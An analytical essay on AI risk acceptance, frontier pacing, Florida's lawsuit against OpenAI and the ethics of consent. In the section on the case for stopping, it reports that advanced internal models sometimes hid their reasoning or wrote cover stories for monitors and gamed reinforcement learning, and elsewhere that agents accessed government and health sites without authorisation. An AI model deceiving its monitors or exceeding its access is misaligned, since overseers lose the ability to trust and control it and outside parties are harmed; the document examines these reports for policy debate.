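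Anthropic does accept some misuse, although Amodei doesn't put it as bluntly as Altman. Eight weeks after Altman's interview, he wrote that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", adding that the right choices can make them very small. The June proposal would allow more misuse than that sentence suggests. Its blocking power covers only four risks, so a model that helped people write convincing romance scams or fake product reviews could go on sale as long as it passed the other tests. The victims would have to rely on other laws, which Amodei wants to keep strong. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation.

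The two men are close on scams but further apart on hacking. Altman told Politico that he would not trade broad access for a guarantee of no major hacks, while Amodei would let the government stop a release because of what the model could do for hackers. The gap could still be small, depending on how much hacking a regulator would call "unacceptable", a word Amodei did not define in June. OpenAI itself had reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

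### Self-interest and the large firms

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not trust him to set the pace. Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Amodei nearly says so himself when he writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but still did not delay the share sale.

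Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in November that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that breaks ranks can endanger the public. Karpf's objection therefore applies mainly to voluntary pacing, and much less to a law that also binds Anthropic. The same is true of his criticism of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can report a problem but can't fine the company or stop a training run. The law Amodei now proposes would at least let the government stop the run.

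A law could still favour the companies that are already large. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic usually replies that the rules would apply only at the frontier. The compute threshold is meant to exempt smaller companies that are not working there, and the legal publication Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to reduce the hurdles for them.

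This is a fair answer about the cost of testing, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have someone test it. But computing power gets cheaper, so a threshold that covers five companies today could cover fifty in a few years unless someone keeps raising it.

Limits on speed are more worrying for competition, because a company that is behind has to improve faster than the leader to catch up, and a uniform limit would prevent that. Amodei's waiting period is milder. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a challenger might still be free to catch up with the existing frontier, but not to go far beyond it. Palihapitiya's point about open source also has some merit. A developer that must protect its weights and be able to reverse a release can hardly publish those weights for anyone to download. Small companies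 that build on free models would then have to buy access from a few large companies whenever they wanted the best models.

### Restraint by one company

Anthropic called for a slowdown in September. Its first step gave outsiders access, as Franzen pointed out, but did not pause or slow its training runs. The company had already explained why it would not pause alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes its statement, via the newsletter The Deep View, that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

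By the end of November, Anthropic was doing a little more. Stanton reports that it now waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research on improving future models. Anthropic had also postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. These measures slow development, but only slightly. If a company finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about an eighth at most, and probably by less, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

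Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and that this makes its rivals run faster in both races. Amodei admits a tension, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more power to pull other companies towards safer practices but also accelerates the field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case against pausing alone, since by his account Anthropic would lose only some of its influence over its rivals if it fell behind.

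## The public reaction and the question of consent

Altman and Amodei disagree about how much harm from AI the world should accept. Many of Altman's critics in October made the more basic objection that the decision was not his to make.

By the day after the interview, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had said "no dice" to the idea that "a handful of tech oligarchs" would decide for everyone else, Sunil reports. In mid-October, DeSantis returned to the subject in West Palm Beach, saying of Altman, "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us", as quoted in International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI* (2026).

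Taken literally, this criticism is a little unfair, because Altman was giving an interviewer his opinion about what the world should accept, and people don't have to be elected to do that. But OpenAI also decides when to release its models, and where no law applies, that decision determines how much risk other people run. DeSantis's complaint about a few laboratories distributing AI's risks was much like Altman's earlier statement that it would be unacceptable for one laboratory to distribute its benefits.

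DeSantis also doubted the benefits, at least in health care. He argued that most businesses will not pay what AI companies charge unless they can "monetize" the tools. Hospitals and insurers can, he said, so they buy the tools, and the patient ends up "getting lost in the shuffle". His claim is about who gains, so it could be true even if the tools work. It would describe a hospital that used AI to bill insurers more profitably, but not one that used it to find tumours earlier. The reported remarks include no figures for either use. He then called many AI developers "transhumanists" who would be comfortable with machines displacing people, which is hard to connect with Altman's remark, since Altman had justified it partly by human agency.

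Republicans are divided over whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. Earlier in the year, DeSantis failed to get what he called an AI "bill of rights" through the Florida legislature, where House leaders argued that the issue belonged to the federal government. Trump has tried to limit state regulation, but Byron Donalds, his preferred candidate to succeed DeSantis, said in June that states "need to lead", according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026).

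### Motives, other harms and the missing defenders

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent AI sceptic, responded on the day of the interview. He accused Altman of "saying the quiet part out loud" and took him to mean that the public should put up with the harm so that people like Altman could become "rich and powerful".

The word "rich" needs some care, because Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. But OpenAI earns more when access expands, and a chief executive can become powerful without owning shares. OpenAI might even earn money from the harm. Sunil mentions a Vanity Fair interview in which Altman warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rivals' open-source models and suggested that OpenAI could help its customers defend themselves. That is a good reason for someone else to check his estimate that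 the good exceeds the bad by orders of magnitude.

Thubron (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening*, objected that plenty of bad things had happened already. His list includes job losses, noise and pollution from data centres, copyright infringement and the loss of critical thinking. It hardly overlaps with Altman's list of hacks, scams and misuse. Data centres make noise even when nobody misuses AI, so better defences against criminals would not help the people who live next to them. Altman's account of resilience therefore leaves out much of what annoys the public about AI.

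In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, published in the left-leaning American magazine The New Republic, Aronoff (2026) argued that technology executives benefit when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of regulation. The magazine also ran the article as *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?*, with a subheading that called Altman's dominance of the conversation even worse than his opinion.

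She has a point about this interview. Bordelon asked about rules, and Altman gave a fairly substantial answer about which ones he wanted, but the argument that followed was largely about his character. But focusing on an executive can also lead people to consider regulation. Altman's remark gave DeSantis an occasion to demand more protection from AI, and it drew new attention to a lawsuit that Florida had filed four months earlier.

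Defenders were much less visible. Sunil quotes DeSantis and Marcus but nobody on Altman's side, and Thubron quotes only Marcus. Wheatley's article in SiliconANGLE was probably the most sympathetic account. It presented the remarks as a sensible programme for regulators, though this was an interpretation and not quite an endorsement. Trump's executive order of December 2025, which Latin Times quotes, said that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". That is close to Altman's lighter touch, but the order came ten months before he spoke.

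Few people defended Altman, but that is weak evidence that few agreed with him. Legislators, for example, accept some harm whenever they set a speed limit, but they rarely say so publicly.

### Headlines and the quotation

Some of the anger was about words Altman did not use. In the version most outlets printed, he said the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Stanciuc's article in The Next Web quotes that sentence correctly, but its headline has him saying the world "should accept some harm from AI", in quotation marks. The phrase is a fair paraphrase of half the sentence, but readers will take the quotation marks to mean that he said it. Kanchwala's headline in the Free Press Journal also puts a paraphrase in quotation marks, "Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits", though it at least mentions the benefits, which The Next Web's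 headline omits.

Tangermann's headline in Futurism, which has no quotation marks, says the world "Is Going to Have to Suffer for the Glories of AI". This changes the meaning more, because "going to have to" removes the choice that "should accept" leaves the world. The quoted remarks also don't support Tangermann's claim that Altman wanted to give the industry a pass as its models continue to break into foreign governments and agencies. Altman asked for a lighter touch on misuse but ruled out accepting a serious loss of control, and an AI agent that breaks into a government's computers without instructions is closer to a loss of control.

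Some headlines were accurate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* quoted his words exactly and added "Wait, how bad?" Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman for saying world should accept 'some bad things'* (2026) mentioned the benefits too. But neither headline said that he had excluded catastrophic risks, and someone who saw only the headlines could easily have thought he was willing to risk everyone's life. The headline of Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) described the reaction as "horror".

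According to Sunil, Fortune called the remarks a "tone shift" because Altman had sounded more cautious in a recent interview with the magazine. In that interview, he rejected even a one-in-ten chance that AI would kill people this decade, and he denied that OpenAI had taken such a risk or ever would. The two interviews are compatible if he meant killing people on a huge scale, since he rejected catastrophe in both, but his emphasis shifted from what he would refuse to what he would tolerate.

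### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

The lawsuit began well before the remark. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, whom DeSantis appointed in 2025, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court of rural Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Altman personally as defendants. In its first numbered paragraph, the office responds to OpenAI's web page about parental controls with the words "Not so". The complaint is 83 pages long, according to Waagmeester (2026) in *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*.

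Florida's main claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act by misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. The state also accuses the company of negligence, failing to warn users and creating a public nuisance (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Much of the case concerns children. Florida alleges that ChatGPT gave them dangerous answers about self-harm, violence and planning crimes, and that OpenAI collected personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

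Some of the alleged victims were not users. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and wounded five. State prosecutors opened a separate criminal investigation after reading the gunman's conversations with the chatbot, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The extent of the company's responsibility depends heavily on whether he would have attacked without ChatGPT, which is hard to determine from a record of what he asked and what it answered.

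For most of the summer the two sides argued about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint refers to the federal children's privacy law. Florida replied on 10 July that it was suing only under state law and asked the judge to return the case to state court, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The judge agreed, as Dickerson (2026) reported in mid-September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

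Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI until the case ends. According to The Next Web's *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (2026), the order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop the company from misrepresenting the product's safety. It would also restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

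A Florida judge normally grants such an order only if the applicant will probably win, would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and the order would serve the public interest. The requests about children fit this test fairly well because they follow directly from the complaint. The ban on new models is harder to justify under a consumer-protection law, since an unreleased model has not deceived any customers. Uthmeier's lawyers supported the ban by citing the Hugging Face breach, attempted hacks of United States government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health-statistics portal. They also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models. Walker and Lotz add that most of those examined so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

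Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, reports Uthmeier's argument that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology. His lawyers wrote that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", an allusion to Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

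The comparison is clever but not quite right, because Altman had backed a slowdown by the whole industry. An order against OpenAI alone would restrain one company while its rivals carried on. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made that objection when he asked for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Still, OpenAI had just voluntarily paused training of its most capable models, so the order might have had little effect at first. The main difference is that a court would have decided when OpenAI could resume training.

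The suit was still pending in mid-October. Rohrer (2026) notes in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that the request for an injunction is part of the original case, so the court can rule on it without deciding the whole dispute.

### The argument from consent

The critics' best argument is about consent, and DeSantis and Marcus each gave part of it. In full it runs roughly as follows:

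1. The people whom AI harms are often not the people who gain from it.
2. They did not agree to the risk and have no practical way to avoid it.
3. The person proposing the bargain leads a company that profits if the world accepts it.
4. It is wrong to impose a serious risk on people for the benefit of others unless they have agreed to it, or have had a fair say in the rules and some protection if things go wrong.
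5. So the world should not accept Altman's bargain merely because the total good exceeds the total harm.

The argument holds even if Altman is right that AI does orders of magnitude more good than harm, because the size of the total benefit does not determine who receives it.

Suppose a retired man of 78 has never used a chatbot. He gets a call in what sounds like his granddaughter's voice. The caller says she is in jail and needs $9,000 for bail, and he sends it. A criminal had used an AI tool to copy his granddaughter's voice from a video.

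Much of Altman's case doesn't help this man. Altman wants people to have agency, but here it was the criminal who had it. The man can't protect himself by refusing to use AI, because he was already refusing. He also won't get his $9,000 back if his bank improves its defences afterwards.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, though, because he has probably gained something from AI without ever using it. His bank may have used AI to stop three earlier frauds that he never heard about, and he may live longer because of a drug that researchers found with it. Criminals also made this sort of call before they could clone voices, so AI increased his risk rather than creating it. If someone had explained these benefits and risks to him a year earlier, with accurate odds, he might well have accepted them.

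But nobody did describe the bargain to him. Even if he would have accepted it, that is different from actually accepting it, particularly when the party guessing at his answer makes money if it is yes. A ChatGPT user at least chose to open an account and can close it. Few people read the terms, so this consent is weak, but it is more than the retired man gave.

### What Starr's study found about chosen risks

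Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had run a nuclear-reactor company, tried to measure how much this difference matters to people. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, his 1969 paper in *Science*, divided risky activities into voluntary and involuntary ones. Each person weighed up a voluntary activity, such as skiing, hunting or smoking, by their own values. An activity was involuntary if a "controlling body", such as a government agency or a group of leaders, set the options for everyone, as with the electricity supply.

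For each activity, he estimated deaths per person per hour of exposure and the benefit in dollars per person, based on what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income. He assumed that American society had reached a tolerable balance between the two by trial and error, so he could infer from accident statistics what risks people were willing to accept.

Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that offer the same benefit. He wrote that people are "loathe to let others do unto us what we happily do to ourselves". By this measure, someone who accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from a hobby would tolerate only a 1-in-10-million chance of dying from a power station that benefited them equally.

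He also found that the acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit. People would accept 8 times the risk for double the benefit, and 1,000 times the risk for 10 times the benefit, which would fully offset their lower tolerance for risks they don't choose. Starr compared risk with the benefit per person in the group that bears it, so this finding supports Altman less than it seems to, even though he expects far more than ten times as much good as bad. For example, the hours a student saves with ChatGPT do not make the retired man's risk more acceptable to him.

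Later researchers doubted Starr's exact figures. Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen reanalyzed his data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the method used. His main assumption, that people accept the risks they tolerate, is also doubtful. People may tolerate a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. American drivers tolerated cars without seat belts in 1960, but that doesn't prove they had considered the risk and approved of it.

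In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, though the level of risk they considered acceptable rose with the benefit. But voluntariness was only one of nine qualities of risk that the researchers studied. Others included how new a risk was, how well science understood it, how much control people had over it and how much they dreaded it.

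Starr's general finding is therefore better supported than his number. People seem to want stricter limits on risks that others impose on them, though part of the reason may be that such risks are often also unfamiliar or hard to control. AI is both, even for people who choose to use it. Starr also counted only deaths, so his factor of 1,000 can't be used to decide how many scams are too many.

### Whether anyone can consent for the public

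Altman's defenders can reply that every technology puts some risk on people who never agreed to it. Cars kill pedestrians who have never learned to drive. If everyone put at risk had a veto, there would be no cars, electricity grid or vaccines. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as a patient who dies in 2031 of a disease that faster progress would have cured in 2030. So the lack of individual consent can't be a decisive objection to AI, because the same objection would rule out almost everything, including slowing AI down.

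I think this reply works against a strict version of the argument, in which each person must agree. It is weaker against the fourth premise, which also allows for a fair say and some protection. Pedestrians have both, since they can vote for speed limits and most drivers must carry insurance that pays if they injure someone. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a similar test, in which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

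Whether the retired man's case passes that test depends on the rules around him. If his bank had to refund him, or AI companies had to pay when their carelessness made the fraud possible, he would be sharing the risk with others. Without either rule, he bears the loss for other people's convenience. The consent argument therefore supports liability and compensation more strongly than it supports stopping AI.

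The other reply is that elected governments can consent for the public. They do it whenever they license a chemical plant, even though some of the people living nearby always vote against it. This also answers the third premise, because Altman's profit no longer matters if somebody else decides. He could add that he supports federal legislation and was only telling voters and legislators what he thought they should choose.

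It is hard to identify when any government agreed to the bargain Altman described in October, though. Walker and Lotz write that the federal government has declined to enact guardrails. The accord that executives signed at the White House in September was only "morally binding", according to Tangermann. Washington's inaction may be a choice, since Trump won election and his administration openly prefers light regulation. But it could also be that Congress is unable to pass legislation. Donalds, a member of Congress, said in June that it is "so difficult getting good policy through that place".

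National borders also complicate consent. Altman spoke of what "the world" should accept, but no American government can consent on behalf of the Australians whose health portal an OpenAI agent entered. Florida's lawsuit raises a similar problem. If the judge in Highlands County stopped OpenAI from developing new models, the order would affect people in every country where the company sells them, almost none of whom vote in Florida.

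### What a poll would have to ask

Polls might indicate whether the public would consent, but they can't substitute for anyone's consent. Pollsters usually ask whether AI makes people excited or nervous, or how much it worries them.

Such questions measure concern, but not how many people agree with Altman's bargain. A person who fears that AI could end humanity might still accept the bargain, because Altman excluded such risks from it. Someone else might think AI is developing at the right speed but be furious that nobody refunds the victims of voice-cloning scams.

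The answers also depend on where people live. Ipsos has generally found in its international polls that people in much of Asia are more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Governments might therefore get quite different answers if they asked their citizens to accept some bad things in exchange for the benefits of AI. To test this bargain, pollsters would have to name a harm and a benefit, say who gets each, and ask whether the exchange is acceptable. People would probably answer differently if told that the harm would fall on them.

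## Whether to slow AI development, and where Altman stands

How much harm the public would be accepting depends partly on how fast AI changes. A bank can protect its customers better against a kind of fraud it has known for two years than against one that appeared last month. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that development was moving too fast. Some of their staff wanted to stop training frontier models altogether, while the White House opposed any slowdown.

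### The case for stopping

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he had helped build the capabilities he was warning about. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he started at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic this year because he considered it more cautious. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

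Coxon blamed competition more than carelessness. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", he said in an interview published the next day (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). If he is right, replacing the executives with more careful people would not help much, because they would face the same pressure. He gave up his shares just as Anthropic was preparing to go public, which suggests that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong. Stronger support came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

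Coxon, as quoted, accuses the companies of racing but does not say what they should do instead. Some insiders were more explicit in November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others said the companies should stop training new models entirely. Mills does not say how many people held each view, so the article is good evidence that employees were having this argument, but not of which view had more support.

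The insiders question whether anyone can still check a model. Developers test a model before they rely on it, and they read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. But much of its training is reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores, and a capable model can learn to get those scores by cheating. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", in which case a good test result would mean very little.

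This is a serious problem for pacing, because a developer can't wait for safety work to catch up without some way of telling when it has. With unreliable tests, a company might wait three months, get reassuring results and carry on with a model that was no safer. Supporters of pacing can answer that the checks still partly work, since somebody did catch the cover stories, and that developers would use the extra time to improve them while models still make mistakes that people can detect. That seems reasonable for the models of 2026, but it depends on developers noticing when their checks stop working, which a deceptive model would make difficult.

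If only OpenAI and Anthropic stopped developing AI, their competitors would catch up and then face the same decision. A stop would also need a condition for starting again, and people who distrust the existing tests would have to say which test they would trust.

Insiders also debated a halfway measure, in which companies would keep training frontier models but only use them internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The breach of Hugging Face supports this, because the model mainly responsible had never gone on sale.

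### Pacing, and the White House's objection

Amodei's essay of 12 September, which asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, won support from his rivals within hours. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind also joined the call, according to the Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026), which gets the company's name wrong. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" soon afterwards. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development.

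So many competitors could agree partly because they had committed to little so far. Musk's reported endorsement was three words long, and a company can support pacing AI development without saying how fast it should go.

David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the companies to go ahead and slow down by themselves. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", he wrote in a post that the Washington Free Beacon quoted at length and endorsed. He accused them of wanting to form a cartel. He also thought they already had good commercial reasons to be careful, because a company faces huge liability claims if its product enables a damaging cyberattack, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably.

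Sacks is right that one company can pause without asking anybody, and OpenAI had done so a month earlier. His argument from liability also works for ordinary failures, but it works much less well for very large ones, because a company can't pay more than it has. An attack that does $500 billion of damage would ruin a company worth $500 billion just as completely as one that does $5 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no further reason to prevent the larger attack. Liability also doesn't protect a careful company from a rival that is willing to take the risk.

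President Trump's objection was about China. On 13 September he said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that whoever wins AI wins, though he allowed that "We could put guardrails". ABC News' *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026) reports that he also expected "more good than bad" from the technology, which is close to what Altman told Politico three weeks later. The day after his 13 September remarks, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice-President JD Vance said the administration was concerned about AI, but that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

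Trump and Sacks were asking for slightly different things. Sacks did not mind if the companies slowed down, as long as they did not try to change the law. But if OpenAI and Anthropic had taken his advice and stopped, the United States might have lost the lead that Trump wanted to keep.

### What Altman agreed to in September

In late July, Altman said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. He was more direct on 12 September, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea, said that OpenAI would do the same, and promised more details soon. Altman added that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks.

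Anthropic's version of this access includes desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings. The right to publish is probably the most important, because an evaluator without it could find that a company had broken its safety commitments and be unable to tell anyone. In his reported reply, Altman did not say whether OpenAI's evaluators would have that right.

He had thus accepted the first of Amodei's three steps and the general aim of the other two, without committing OpenAI to any limit on speed. Late the following day he published a longer statement, which Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, describes as his most detailed yet on pacing. He wrote that the world must avoid both losing control of the future to AI and concentrating too much power in too few hands, whether those of one country or one lab. He said that avoiding both "requires walking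 a narrow middle path".

The path is narrow because the simplest remedy for each danger makes the other worse. Publishing the weights of the most powerful models would keep any one company from controlling them, but nobody could then recall a dangerous one. Leaving them all with one careful laboratory, which Altman rejected again in October, would make a dangerous model easy to recall but give that laboratory enormous power over everyone else.

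Altman also said in the statement that companies' earlier safety policies dealt mainly with releasing finished models, and that attention now had to shift to what happens during development. OpenAI had therefore begun to write a "safety case" before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expected to make a model meaningfully more capable. The term comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where the operator must argue, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough to run, and the regulator does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

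In those industries, though, someone outside the company can reject the case. In an interview that Fortune published on 15 September, Altman said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it could make a credible case that people could control and monitor it, and that it was aligned with human intent. As he described it, OpenAI would write the case itself, and he did not name an outsider who could reject it. How much this commitment slows the company depends on who decides whether the case is credible.

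Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. But he accepted that it would be slower than it could be, and that safety cases and monitoring were costly. He thought these tradeoffs well worth making, since "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This put him at odds with Trump, who treated competition with China as the reason not to slow down.

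### The antitrust waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

American competition law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the three bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, the price goes up, and the agreement is illegal even if unwritten. Rival AI companies may legally discuss safety, but a record of their executives discussing how fast each should improve its products would look a lot like evidence of an illegal agreement.

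Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver. In Constantin's summary, it would let competitors talk about safety without the talks creating a legal problem, and governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. A US waiver would not settle the matter in Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and its only comparable guidance for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability.

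Good intentions would be a risky defence for AI companies that agreed to slow down without a waiver. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that members who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to accept the claimed dangers of competition itself as a defence. AI companies would be making almost the same argument if they said they had agreed to slow down because racing makes them cut corners.

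Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before it started. That is correct for the things he had promised, because one company can admit evaluators, write safety cases and pause its own training without anyone else's agreement, as Sacks had pointed out. A common limit on the speed of progress, however, requires an agreement between companies. Altman and Amodei were therefore talking about different steps more than they were contradicting each other about the exemption.

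On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Whatever its merits, the suit showed that Amodei's concern about the law had some basis.

The subscribers must show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that alleging that competitors behaved alike is not enough, because companies often do so independently. The executives endorsed one another's statements in public, which suggests an agreement more strongly than similar behaviour does. Still, agreeing with an essay is different from promising a rival that you will delay a product, and letting in evaluators does not by itself make a chatbot worse or more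 expensive.

The companies' most convincing defence against the suit might be that they kept releasing better models as quickly as before. But that is also the best evidence that they did not mean what they said about slowing down.

### Whether a slowdown fits the October remark

In September Altman said that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness, and in October he said that the world should accept some bad things from AI. The two statements are compatible if he wants to slow development to address catastrophic risks but tolerate ordinary misuse. For example, OpenAI could delay its next model for six months to make sure that people can control it, while letting anyone use the current one with few restrictions. Criminals would still use the current model for scams, which Altman would accept for the sake of broad access.

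The two policies even complement each other. His plan for ordinary harm relies on banks, hospitals and software companies improving their defences as they learn about new attacks. Six months without a more capable model would give them more time to do this.

Altman's stance on hacking is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's decisions. In October he was willing to risk major hacks for the sake of broad access. Two months earlier, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI thus planned to slow down over the same kind of harm that Altman was later willing to tolerate. Altman can reply that a criminal who uses AI to break into one company is very different from a model that can break into many well-protected systems without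 human help. But that is a difference of degree, so somebody has to decide how serious the risk must be to justify slowing down.

Pacing also has a drawback that Altman leaves out of his October argument. If the good from AI outweighs the harm by as much as he thinks, delaying a better model by six months means losing a great deal of good. He thinks the delay is worthwhile anyway, presumably because a catastrophe could outweigh all that good. But then his estimate of the benefits supports letting people use existing models and has little to do with how fast OpenAI should train new ones.

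His position fails if companies slow only their releases. Their staff would have ever more capable models while the public used older ones, and that gap is a form of the concentrated power he warned about. Mills reports that some people see keeping frontier intelligence inside the top companies as a solution, with outsiders getting access through products for science, mathematics and business. This is close to the single-lab arrangement that Altman rejected, except that several laboratories would distribute the benefits. To avoid both of the dangers he raised, companies would have to slow training as well.

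### What OpenAI paused and for how long

OpenAI did slow its training in the summer. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then resumed the work piece by piece. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was also pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

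OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives the fullest account. By then the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. Monitoring was also using more computing power than before, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of what the monitored models themselves used. When the monitors raised the most serious kind of alert, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was false. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity.

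These were real sacrifices, but they did not hold Astra back for long. The large run resumed on 28 August, and Fortune dates Astra's public debut to 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI may have finished its safeguards quickly, or the slowdown may have been mild. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI originally planned to release Astra, so they can't tell how long the delay was, or whether there was one.

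Five days after the release, OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Altman said he had not expected such an advance so soon. OpenAI's capabilities had evidently kept growing during the summer's pauses.

The second halt came at the end of September. On Friday the 25th, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping,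 to share information on AI dangers.

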